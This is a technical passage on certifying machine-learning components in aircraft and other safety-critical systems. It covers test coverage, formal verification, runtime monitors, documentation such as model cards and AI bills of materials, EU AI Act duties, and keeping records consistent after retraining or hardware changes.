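A network with a million eight-bit weights has 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible settings. With 60,000 training pictures, the last term of the bound is about 6.8, or 680%. The bound is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

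Researchers have derived tighter bounds, some based on the size of the weights. The MLEAP Consortium reviewed the field for EASA and warned that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that used such a measure to choose between two models could pick the worse one. For large networks, teams will probably rely mainly on the test-set bound to meet LM-14, so this objective adds little to the performance test in LM-09.

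Another approach is to reduce how much the component has to generalise. Durand and colleagues train on every runway where the aircraft will operate, at 65 airports plus alternates, and call this "healthy overfitting". This is sensible for a cargo airline with fixed routes. Test flights to those airports then provide evidence of how the component handles new weather and light at familiar runways, but the airline would need new evidence before adding an airport.

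### Counting neurons and situations

Neuron coverage, one of the proposed replacements for code coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold in at least one test. It is based on the assumption that tests that activate more neurons will find more faults.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards particular answers. A project that had to reach 95% neuron coverage might therefore end up with worse tests. Low coverage can still be a reason to look for missing test conditions, but the evidence is against using neuron coverage as a target.

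Situation coverage counts conditions in the outside world:

situation coverage = situations tested / situations listed

Engineers can link a situation, such as a wet runway at dusk with the lights off, to a requirement and an attribute of the operational design domain (ODD), which they cannot do for a neuron. Shahbeigi and colleagues cite a situation-coverage approach for choosing the relevant attributes and deciding how finely to divide them.

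Coverage, like a count of training data, leaves out any situation that nobody listed. It also doesn't measure how well the team tested each listed situation, because one picture is enough to count it as covered. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one situation is below 1% takes about 300 independent pictures without a failure. Showing this for all 32 situations of a pairwise plan at once takes about 640 pictures per situation, or roughly 20,000 in total. Covering all 65,536 combinations of eight attributes this way would take tens of millions. Teams can therefore do this statistical testing only for a short list of situations, which they have to choose from the hazard analysis.

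### Proofs about networks

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that a property holds for every input in a region. For example, the network in the altimeter monitor from earlier is *y* = relu(*a* − *b*) + relu(*b* − *a*). Suppose *a* is between 1,990 and 2,010 feet, *b* is between 1,980 and 2,000 feet, and the engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 35.

A verifier first computes the range of each unit's output. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −10 and 30, so the first unit outputs at most 30 and the second at most 10. Their sum has an upper limit of 40, which is too high to prove the property. The two units cannot both be positive at once, so the verifier can lower this limit by splitting the problem into two cases. When *a* is at least *b*, the second unit is zero and *y* is at most 30. When *a* is below *b*, the first unit is zero and *y* is at most 10. Both cases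 satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

This method is called branch and bound. Each unit whose sign is uncertain may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10<sup>15</sup> cases. Better tools find tighter limits, so they need fewer splits.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the annual comparison of these tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers set 25 groups of problems and allowed at most six hours of computing for each group. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, a reasonable penalty for tools meant to provide certainty. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with limits calculated quickly on graphics processors. Its developers report that a new technique more than halved the running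 time on one kind of problem, proving that a controlled system will settle into a stable state.

The problems ranged from small collision-avoidance networks to VGGNet-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. At least four of the tools attempted VGGNet-16. Based on the 2023 competition, the National Academies had judged that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

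Formal proofs are limited in coverage as well as size. A typical proof covers one picture and small changes to it, so proofs for 3,488 test pictures would cover 3,488 tiny regions and leave the inputs between them unchecked. EASA also describes formal methods as limited to local evaluations so far. The 2026 proof covered all 2<sup>32</sup> internet addresses, but for a small network with a known rule.

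A proof also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and the National Academies note that a simple formula for altering pixels often cannot describe changes in conditions such as weather. They mention work in which a generative model learns what such a change looks like and a verifier then checks the network against the learned model. The proof would then apply to real weather only to the extent that the generative model represents it accurately.

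For now, proofs are most valuable for networks, such as controllers and replacements for tables, that have few inputs and requirements engineers can state exactly. CORA, another tool in the competition, can check whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. For a camera network, a verifier is more useful for finding errors. EASA suggests using one to search for misleading inputs and adding them to the training data. If the search starts from test pictures, this also uses up the test set.

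### Monitors and backup functions

When neither tests nor proofs can reach the required rate, engineers can add a runtime monitor, like the one for the battery estimator, and a conventional backup that takes over when the monitor rejects the model's output. The chance of a dangerous output is then

*P*(model wrong) × *P*(monitor accepts, given that the model is wrong)

In Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table, a wrong position may occur in at most one approach in 10 million. Testing a camera system alone to that level would take 30 million approaches. If the system is wrong in one approach in 10,000, a monitor can miss up to one wrong position in 1,000 and the limit is still met. Testing both to these levels would take 30,000 approaches without a system failure and about 3,000 wrong positions that the monitor rejects.

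If engineers waited for those 3,000 wrong positions to occur naturally, they would again need about 30 million approaches. They can create errors artificially, but only the kinds they have thought of. The stronger argument for a monitor is that engineers can read its rules. A rule that rejects any camera position more than 50 metres from the GPS position works whatever caused the error, even if nobody has thought of that cause. Engineers can trace the rule to a requirement, review its code and apply the ordinary coverage measures to it.

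Durand and colleagues' landing system includes several such checks. It discards detections with confidence below 0.7. A health monitor tests whether the runway is the expected one, whether its corners form a plausible shape and whether the position has jumped. The system also compares the result with GPS and with the airport's radio landing guidance.

Some of these checks are more independent of the model than others. The confidence score comes from the same network, which may be just as confident when it is wrong. If the detector mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the shape is plausible and the position doesn't jump, so those checks pass. Comparison with GPS would expose the error, but that check is unavailable when the GPS signal is jammed, which is when the aircraft most needs the camera. A team that multiplies the model's failure probability by the monitor's therefore has to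 measure the monitor's performance in the conditions that make the model fail. If fog makes both the camera and the monitor's sensor unreliable, the real risk may be far higher than the product of their average failure rates.

The backup also has to be able to do the job. At an airport with radio guidance, that guidance can replace the camera, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of the camera's good position estimates would be a minor nuisance. At an airport without it, each false alarm might mean an abandoned landing. For some functions, such as recognising pedestrians, no conventional program performs well enough to take over, and the only fallback is to slow down or stop.

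Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are the hardest to build conventionally, because nobody can write a simple rule for recognizing pictures unlike those used in training. Engineers often train a second model instead, but it needs its own data and tests and has no more trace links than the first. The National Academies note that data for such a detector is difficult to collect because developers can't easily anticipate how new things will appear in the system's surroundings.

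## Documenting a model and how it was produced

A test result is evidence about one version of a model. To rely on the result, engineers need to know which version they tested, how they made it and which requirement they were checking. They keep different records for each of these, and an excellent record of one may be no help in establishing the others.

### Description, lineage and certification records

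A model is usually described in a model card, a short document that helps people decide whether the model suits their purpose. It covers the model's intended use, training data, test results and limitations. A datasheet does the same for a data set, covering who collected the data, how they labelled it and what it is suitable for.

A lineage record lists the data, code, settings and tools that produced a particular version of a model. Engineers use it to rebuild the model or look for the cause of a fault. A certification record links each claim about the model to a requirement and to the result of a check on a particular version. It is therefore the learned component's part of the trace matrix.

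For RD-14, the imaginary runway detector, the records might contain the following.

| Record | Content for RD-14 | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and datasheet | Finds runways by day and at dusk; trained on labelled pictures from named airports; finds 96% of runways at dusk; misses more on wet runways | What the model is for and roughly how well it works |
| Lineage record | Version 7 of the pictures, training code, settings, random seeds, software versions, processors | How the team made this version, and which other versions share its data |
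| Certification record | MLC-7 linked to data requirement DR-11, test slice TS-11, the inference model's result and the reviewer's decision | Whether the version on the aircraft meets the requirement, and who accepted its known failures |

Suppose requirement MLC-7 is that the detector must find the runway in at least 95% of dusk pictures. The trained model finds it in 1,152 of the 1,200 test pictures (96%), and the team puts that figure on the model card. After conversion for the aircraft's chip, the inference model finds it in only 1,134 (94.5%), which fails the requirement. The model card correctly reports the trained model's result, and the lineage record correctly names the conversion tool, but a reviewer can see the failure only in a record that links MLC-7 to the inference model's result.

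Only this record would show that a requirement has no test. A model card may list poor performance on wet runways as a limitation, but it doesn't show whether the safety assessors knew about the problem when they approved the component.

Evidence can also be genuine but come from a different system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version had key differences that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. If the certification record had to link the claim to a result for the MAX version, a reviewer could notice that the only result came from the tanker.

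### When two training runs differ

The lineage record should let engineers rebuild the model, but "rebuild" can mean reproducing the exact weights or producing different weights that perform about as well.

Engineers need the random seeds to get exactly the same weights. A seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures, so the same seed gives the same choices.

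Two training runs with the same seeds may still differ because a graphics processor does many additions at once and may not always combine them in the same order. Order can change the result because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Small differences like this can grow over many training steps. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

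EASA's configuration-management objective includes reproducibility. Applicants have to use version control for the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data. They also identify the training hardware and software, record how the loss changed during training, and provide evidence that the training process is reproducible.

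EASA seems to care more about consistent results than about identical weights. It asks for evidence of reproducibility as part of its objective on choosing a family of models, which should be complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that its results vary widely. Objective LM-11, on the stability of the learning algorithm, is also partly meant to support repeatability. EASA does not specify how closely two runs must agree, so applicants have to propose and defend a tolerance.

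Two training runs can produce versions that score the same but behave differently. If two versions each find the runway in 96% of the 1,200 dusk pictures, each misses it in 48. If their misses are unrelated, the versions will share only about two and disagree on about 92 pictures. The second version therefore needs its own test results and entry in the certification record.

After an incident, the most important record to have is the inference model itself, because investigators can run it on the recorded images and reproduce the failure. To find out why it fails, they may want to retrain it. If they suspect 200 bad labels, for example, they could remove them, retrain and compare the results, but ordinary variation between runs may hide the effect. If the share of runways found varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the bad labels lowered it by 0.2 points,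 the investigators would need about 35 runs with the labels and 35 without them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fixing the random seeds doesn't solve this, because a change in the data alters every later step of training.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies often keep a bill of materials for each product, which lists its components and their licences. When a component turns out to have a flaw, the company can search these lists for the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials also lists models and data sets. A company that learns a data set was mislabelled could then find every model trained on it, if its engineers had recorded each model's training data.

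The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are both machine-readable. SPDX 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models, data sets and software build processes as well as ordinary components. The draft standard ISO/IEC 5962 covers the same areas. CycloneDX reserves property names for a model's parameters and hyperparameters.

The table lists the fields most useful for assurance, with illustrative entries for RD-14.

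| Field | Format | Entry for RD-14 | What an auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version and package address | Both | Runway detector, RD-14 | Whether engineers tested this version |
| Data set | Both | Version 7, 60,000 pictures | Which data requirement each picture serves |
| Hyperparameter | Both | Learning rate 0.001 | Why the team chose it |
| Information about training | SPDX | A paragraph of text | Whether it is detailed enough to repeat the training |
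| Build configuration, with its digest | SPDX | Settings file for the training run | Whether the file includes the random seeds |
| Limitation | Both | More misses on wet runways | Whether the safety assessors accepted it |
| Standard compliance | Both | Name of a standard | Which objectives the team met, and on what evidence |

A digest is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. A matching digest shows that two files are the same, but it is no evidence that the labels inside them are right. In SPDX, the build fields also cover the build's parameters, its start and end times, and the computer's environment variables, so they are the part of the format closest to a lineage record.

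Many of the fields are optional. SPDX's *AI* profile requires a licence entry for each AI package, but *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* sets a minimum count of zero for limitations, information about training and compliance with standards. A supplier can therefore deliver a valid bill of materials that lists no limitations. An integrator who needs these fields has to require them in the contract.

Someone could also fill in the fields from memory or with false information. The tool AIBoMGen reduces this risk by producing the bill of materials during training, recording digests of the data and details of the computing environment, and then signing the result. AICert goes further by using special hardware to tie the training settings and data digests to the finished model. Such tools are useful when a manufacturer buys a model and cannot watch the supplier train it.

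### How completely people fill in the records

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites Pepe and colleagues' analysis of 159,000 models, which found that 14% disclosed their training data, 18% had information on bias and 32% specified a licence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, and several other categories important for transparency appeared in fewer than half.

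The largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covered the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. It used a tool from the software-security group OWASP to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials from each model's public information and score it for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
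|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and the tool then deducts a penalty for missing important fields. Even a score of 54 overstates how well the models are documented, because every model received 20 points for required fields such as the file's format version and serial number, which don't describe the model. The average model received less than a fifth of the points in the model-card category, which covers limitations, evaluation and ethical considerations.

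Of the bills of materials, 73% listed a licence, 39% named a data set and 25% listed hyperparameters. None had an entry for compliance with a standard. These shares are higher than in Pepe and colleagues' analysis, but Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models, so the difference does not show that documentation has improved. The tool may also have missed information recorded in unusual places.

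People who share models on a public site rarely have to satisfy a safety regulator, so these figures are poor evidence of what an aircraft supplier would write. They matter more for a project that starts from a public pretrained model. About 61% of the bills of materials named no data set, and an integrator who chose one of those models could not check whether its training images included any taken at dusk.

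### Agreeing on qualities before testing

Model cards and datasheets describe a model or a data set, but they do not record the requirements the model had to meet. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method to fill this gap, Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE). The method is meant to prevent misunderstandings between the data scientists who build a model and the engineers who have to use it. In one of the paper's examples, the data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product.

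The method has five steps:

1. The model's developers and its future users agree on an accuracy goal and a way to measure it.
2. The developers test and improve the model until it reaches the goal.
3. Developers, users and system owners negotiate the other qualities the model needs, such as robustness and low running costs, and save the list as a specification.
4. The developers measure each quality and compare the result with an acceptable range.
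5. Software combines the specification and the results into a report.

For RD-14, the team might agree on the 95% target for dusk pictures at the start. When the model reaches it, the system engineers might add that the detector must return a result within 50 milliseconds and that slight camera noise must not shift a predicted runway corner by more than three pixels. Maffey and colleagues split the negotiation because machine-learning projects usually begin with exploration, when nobody yet knows what performance is possible.

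MLTE comes closest of these methods to a certification record, because its saved specification gives each test result a written requirement to link to. But in the prototype, the specification only names the qualities. Developers define the acceptable ranges separately, in the code that checks the results. A developer who has just measured 94.5% could set the limit at 94%, and the report would show a pass. A safety-critical team should therefore agree on the acceptable ranges during the negotiation and put them under change control before anyone runs the test. It would also have to link each quality to the system requirement behind it.

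When they published the method, Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with practitioners. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Wu, 2024) provides some evidence that a more formal process would suit mixed teams. Wu interviewed 11 people from nine software companies, including developers, machine-learning scientists and technical leaders, for one to two hours each. They discussed known problems of working together, such as unclear responsibility for testing the whole system, and whether the V-model would help. Wu concluded that the V-model takes extra effort but suits many of these problems well, because it sets clear boundaries between the system and its components and provides for consistent checks at each level.

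The support is modest because Wu found the participants through personal contacts, usually interviewed one person per company, and collected opinions without comparing projects that used the V-model with projects that did not.

### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and must then keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the minimum content in nine points:

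1. a general description, including the intended purpose, the hardware, and how the version relates to earlier ones
2. the development process, including the main design choices and their rationale, any pretrained systems, the computing resources, the origin and labelling of the data, planned changes, and test procedures and results
3. how the system works and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes
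4. why the performance metrics are appropriate
5. the risk management system
6. relevant changes over the system's lifecycle
7. the harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used in their place
8. the EU declaration of conformity
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale

Much of this is description, and the annex mentions datasheets. The test logs and reports, which responsible people must date and sign, belong in a certification record. The fourth point could also be valuable, because developers who have to justify a metric are more likely to notice its flaws. Suppose software for a radiotherapy machine outlines tumours on scans, and its developers measure the share of total tumour area the outlines cover. The software could score well while missing every small tumour.

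However, Annex IV does not require the provider to document random seeds, prove that it can rebuild the model, or link each engineering requirement to its own test, so a provider could meet all nine points and still have no trace matrix.

The obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, largely because the supporting standards were late. The start dates now depend on the kind of system.

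| High-risk system | Duty to produce Annex IV documentation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply | Direct | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Direct, in one set with the product's other documents | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
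| Aircraft and cars, also in Section B | Not direct; depends on each sector's own rules | No single date |

An aircraft manufacturer has to follow EASA's rulemaking more closely than Annex IV. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product's own law is at least as strict. Smaller companies can use a simplified documentation form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

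Providers who sell a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as they do not significantly change its design. A company that retrains its model will have to judge whether the new version counts as a significant change.

For now, most providers would have to describe their own solutions under the seventh point. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the others.

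### Paperwork and safety

Critics of documentation object that it takes time away from finding hazards and may make no one safer. Kroll and colleagues take this objection seriously, warning that records can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they borrow from a study of auditing, and that a large volume of irrelevant or wrong documents can be worse than none. Some organisations fill in forms to look compliant, and others bury a risk in so much detail that nobody notices it.

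All 97,940 Hugging Face bills of materials had something in the description field, but Erfan and colleagues found that few of the descriptions were meaningful. A program that only checks whether the field contains text would pass them all. Tying a contract or a law to a completeness score would probably lead people to fill in more fields, but perhaps without adding much information.

Investigators and engineers cannot do certain jobs without records. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached a dangerous state. At Chernobyl, engineers had made seemingly minor changes to parts of the reactor's control rods without keeping adequate records. Kroll and colleagues distinguish traceability, which connects a system's behaviour to particular decisions and requirements, from the weaker idea of transparency.

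Suppose RD-14 misses a runway and investigators find that one contractor mislabelled 3,000 pictures. With lineage records, the manufacturer can find out within hours that RD-12, RD-13 and a taxiway detector were trained on the same pictures, instead of having to withdraw every model or guess which ones are affected. Engineers who want to change a label rule or replace a software library also need these records to work out which models and test results the change affects.

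This argument is much stronger for lineage and certification records than for descriptions, because it is specific about who will use those records and what decisions they will make. It doesn't show that keeping the records prevents accidents, which Kroll and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. They consider documentation necessary but not sufficient, and useful only when people work with it throughout design, testing and incident response, instead of writing it afterwards to satisfy an auditor.

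A manufacturer can test its own records at low cost by asking an engineer from outside the team to retrain a model from the lineage record alone and to trace 30 randomly chosen claims from requirement to test result. If one link in ten is wrong, the engineer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. This check will quickly expose a record that the team filled in only for the auditor, but it won't reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down.

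## Keeping the model and the system's records consistent after changes

Records that pass such an audit can still go out of date when a team retrains the model, replaces a camera or updates a software library. A learned component's records are consistent if the deployed model, its documents, the system's architecture model, the interface descriptions and the hazard analysis all agree. An interface description specifies what one part of a system sends to another, including units, range and timing.

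Records that each look correct can still conflict. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, because no on-board sensor measures it. The network takes 14 flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, each as a number between 0 and 1, so a small program rescales every reading by its sensor's range. With a range of 0 to 6,000 metres, an altitude of 3,000 metres becomes 0.5.

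Suppose a new altimeter has a range of 0 to 8,000 metres, and a programmer updates the rescaling to match the new interface description. An altitude of 3,000 metres is now rescaled to 0.375, which the network was trained to treat as 2,250 metres. The weight estimate may therefore be wrong, even though the altimeter, the program and the network each match their own documents.

Other changes cause similar conflicts. The examples for the runway detector are illustrative.

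| Change | Record that may become wrong | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results and known failures | Confidence scores fall slightly, so a fixed limit of 0.7 rejects more good detections |
| Relabelling | Interface description | Annotators now mark the landing threshold instead of the start of the pavement, so the reported runway moves several hundred feet |
| New sensor | ODD and data requirements | A wider lens makes runways look smaller |
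| Wider ODD | Hazard analysis | The operator adds night landings, but the analysis assumes that the pilot can see the runway |
| New version of a software library | Description of data preparation | The library shrinks pictures by a different method from the one used in training |
| Compression for smaller hardware | Performance results | The compressed model misses runways that the trained model found |

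*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, adds changes in payload, network services, users and permitted tasks. It also warns that a claim about a deployed system can stop being valid without any obvious failure. These conflicts are hard to find because a detector whose documents are wrong usually keeps reporting runways.

### From the trained model to the target computer

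Every project changes the model at least once, by converting the trained model into the inference model. EASA has 12 objectives for this conversion, IMP-01 to IMP-12. The applicant starts from a written description of the trained model and checks that the description is correct. The applicant also sets requirements for memory, running time and how far the two models' outputs may differ.

| Step | What engineers do | What EASA expects |
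|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Turn the weights into constants and delete parts needed only for training | Confirm that behaviour stays the same (IMP-04) |
| Conversion | Rewrite the model in a format that the target's tools can read | Identify each step, its tools and its assumptions (IMP-04) |
| Optimisation | Make the model smaller or faster, for example with simpler number formats | Keep differences within the agreed tolerance (IMP-04) |
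| Compilation | Build the software or hardware item | Follow the ordinary standards, such as DO-178C (IMP-05) |
| Verification | Test the inference model, then the whole component | Show that the model kept its properties, and account for differences between the training and target computers (IMP-06 to IMP-12) |

If an optimisation alters the model's behaviour, the team has to return it to the training stage and test it as part of the model. EASA expects existing standards to cover most of the compilation step but wants new guidance for graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict.

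Rounding a model's weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the last step of a runway detector combines two image features into a score, *s* = 0.46*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.34*x*<sub>2</sub>, and reports a runway if *s* is at least 0.7. An engineer then rounds the weights to 0.5 and 0.3.

| Picture | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
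| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.728, runway | 0.680, no runway |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.688, no runway | 0.720, runway |

Both decisions change, but the number of reported runways stays the same, so a team that compared only the totals would miss both changes. Real conversions round much more finely, often to 256 levels, but they round millions of weights at once.

Only scores close to the limit can cross it. In the earlier example, the trained version of RD-14 found the runway in 1,152 of 1,200 dusk pictures, and the requirement was 95%, or 1,140. Suppose the conversion never moves a score by more than 0.005, and 24 of the 1,152 scores are less than 0.005 above the limit. The inference model could then miss the runway in all 24 of those pictures and find it in only 1,128. The trained model's margin of 12 pictures was too small for that conversion, so the inference model's failing result of 1,134 was foreseeable.

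Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, generalise this reasoning. If a requirement limits some error measure *M* to *R*, the trained model has to do better than *R* by a margin *g*:

if *M*(trained) ≤ *R* − *g* and no output moves by more than ε, then *M*(inference) ≤ *R*

For the average absolute error, *g* equals ε. If the limit on a runway corner's position is 3 pixels and the trained model's average error is 2.6, the conversion may move each corner by up to 0.4 pixels.

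The published formula for the mean squared error appears to be wrong. It sets *g* = ε² + 2ε|*b*|, where the bias *b* is the average signed error. Suppose the trained model places a corner 2 pixels too far left in one picture and 2 pixels too far right in another. The bias is zero and the mean squared error is 4. If the conversion moves each corner 0.1 pixels further in the direction of its error, the mean squared error becomes 4.41. The formula allows for an increase of 0.01, but the real increase is 0.41. An applicant who relied on the formula could therefore approve a conversion that breaks the requirement. Replacing the bias with the average absolute error gives the right margin.

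Engineers can avoid margins by making the two models' outputs identical. Valot, Fabre and colleagues define four levels of replication. The loosest fixes only the mathematics. Stricter levels also fix the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally how the compiler and processor carry out each operation. The last level matters because some processors multiply and add in a single step, which rounds the result once instead of twice.

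The helicopter project requires identical outputs. Valot and colleagues also had to change the network's design because the target computer may take at most a millisecond to produce the estimate. They replaced the usual sigmoid function, which needs slow exponential calculations, with a clamp that limits values to between 0 and 1. They had to train the network with the clamp, because substituting it in a finished model would change the outputs. For an input of 0, for example, the sigmoid returns 0.5 but the clamp returns 0.

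### A new camera

Suppose RD-14's camera goes out of production. The replacement sends pictures of the same size, at the same rate, through the same connector, so it satisfies the interface description. But its lens covers 80 degrees, and the old one covered 40. From three miles away, a runway 45 metres wide used to fill about 27 of the picture's 2,000 columns, and it now fills about 13. In the pictures the network receives, the runway is now about as wide as it used to be from six miles away.

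An engineer who follows the trace links from the camera would reach these records:

| Record | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| MLC-7, find the runway at dusk from three miles | Keep the requirement, but treat its test results as out of date |
| Interface description | Add the field of view and lens distortion |
| Architecture model | Replace the camera, and check the program that turns corner pixels into a runway position |
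| ODD | Recheck attributes that depend on the camera, such as contrast and blur |
| Data requirement DR-11 | Call for pictures from the new camera |
| Label rule LR-3 | Nothing; annotators mark the same corners |
| Test slice TS-11 | Collect new dusk pictures |
| RD-14 | Test it on the new pictures, and retrain it if it fails |
| Inference model | Convert and verify again if the weights change |
| Runtime monitor | Recalculate any limits measured in pixels |
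| Hazard analysis | Reassess missed runways, and glare, which a wider lens catches more often |

Testing the existing model will probably give the first useful result. If RD-14 passes, the team can keep its weights and avoid reopening the training records. The team could also crop and enlarge the middle of each picture so that runways appear at their old size, but the enlarged picture would contain no more detail, and the cropping rule would be a new derived requirement for the safety assessors.

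EASA lists the objectives that an applicant must revisit after four kinds of change: a new place of use, a new function, a new training environment and a new target computer. For a new target computer, the applicant must revisit the implementation objectives but not the training objectives. For a new version of the training software, the applicant must revisit both, although the data stay the same. Every change requires the final checks that the data, training and component verification are complete. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an earlier certification does not automatically carry over when the target platform or development environment changes.

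A new camera fits none of the four kinds of change well. The closest is a new place of use, because the component's ODD changes. But EASA expects a new place of use to leave the data requirements unchanged, and here DR-11 has to change. Applicants can start from the list, but they still need to follow the links for their own change.

### Why retraining reopens more than a code change

If a programmer changes the altitude switch's threshold from 2,000 to 2,500 feet, a reviewer can see from the edited line that the comparison gives a different result only between those altitudes. Code changes can have distant effects, such as on timing or shared memory, but many are local. Test engineers have taken advantage of this for about thirty years, according to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026). They use tools to find which functions depend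 on an edited line, then repeat only the tests that could be affected.

Those tools don't work directly on a retrained model, because retraining doesn't change the source code they analyse or the graph of dependencies between programs.

A model with only two weights shows how the effects spread. The line *y* = *wx* + *b* fits the examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) perfectly when *w* is 1 and *b* is 0. If an engineer adds the example (3, 6) and refits the line by least squares, *w* becomes 1.9 and *b* becomes −0.6. The model's output at 0 changes from the correct value, 0, to −0.6, although the new example concerned a different part of the range. A large network might be flexible enough to fit all four examples, but engineers cannot assume that it will.

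An improved average can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a retrained version, RD-15, misses the runway in 36 of the 1,200 dusk pictures instead of 48. It may have corrected 40 of the old misses and added 28 new ones. If those 28 are all at one airport, the aircraft now has a different set of failures from the one the safety assessors approved. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark result is better.

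Regression evidence for a retrained model must therefore cover the whole ODD. For RD-15, the team would again need roughly 20,000 failure-free pictures for its 32-situation plan. It could reuse old pictures only if they had not influenced the new model.

Some records don't need to change when a model is retrained. The helicopter project stores the weights as a parameter data item, separate from the program that uses them, so the engineers can replace the weights file and leave the code and its records untouched. They also don't have to repeat the code reviews or coverage analysis. This works only if the new model has the same structure and the code handles any permitted set of weights safely.

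Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected this category because developers must verify all behaviour that results from a parameter file. Valot and colleagues use statistical requirements instead. The average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the estimates must account for more than 80% of the variation in weight. They also require enough test data for 99% confidence that each measure is within 5% of its true value.

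A retrained estimator can meet those average limits and still differ from the old one in a way that matters. Suppose the maximum take-off weight is 10,000 kg and actual weights have a standard deviation of 1,000 kg. An estimator that is 100 kg off on 95% of take-offs and 1,500 kg off on the rest has an average error of 170 kg and accounts for about 88% of the variation, so it meets both limits. Retraining could move the large errors from one kind of take-off to another without changing either figure. The separate file shows that the code is unchanged, but the team still has to compare the old and new versions in each operating condition.

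Engineers can also design the system to limit how far a change spreads. If the operator wants night landings, the engineers can train a second network for night and leave the daylight network alone. The evidence for the daylight network then stays valid, and the switch between the networks is ordinary code. The team would have to test the system carefully at dusk, because the switch operates then and either network may be near the edge of its ODD.

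### Learned components in a system model

Following links by hand works for one camera on one aircraft. Larger projects increasingly keep the architecture in a system model, often written in SysML, a standard modelling language. Engineers represent each part as a block, with ports for what enters and leaves it, and link each block to the requirements it satisfies and the tests that verify it.

A block for RD-14 might have an input port for pictures, an output port for corner positions, ODD limits and links to MLC-7. If the input port specifies a 40-degree field of view and the new camera's output port specifies 80 degrees, a tool can report the mismatch, but only if somebody has recorded both values.

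Werner finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into learning-assurance records. The PYCASX collision-avoidance example shows how such a translation can help. The vertical network's limit of 10,000 feet assumes that neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 5,000 feet per minute. If the operator later allows 6,000 feet per minute, the limit for the network's one-minute horizon should become 2 × 6,000 × 1 = 12,000 feet, but the training data do not extend that far. A system model would expose this gap if it stored the limit as a formula rather than only as "10,000 feet".

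But a block describes the component from outside. RD-15 can replace RD-14 with the same ports and ODD and still fail at different airports. The block needs to name the exact version of the inference model, preferably by its digest, and that entry has to change with each release. Even then, the system model contains claims about the network's behaviour that only tests can confirm.

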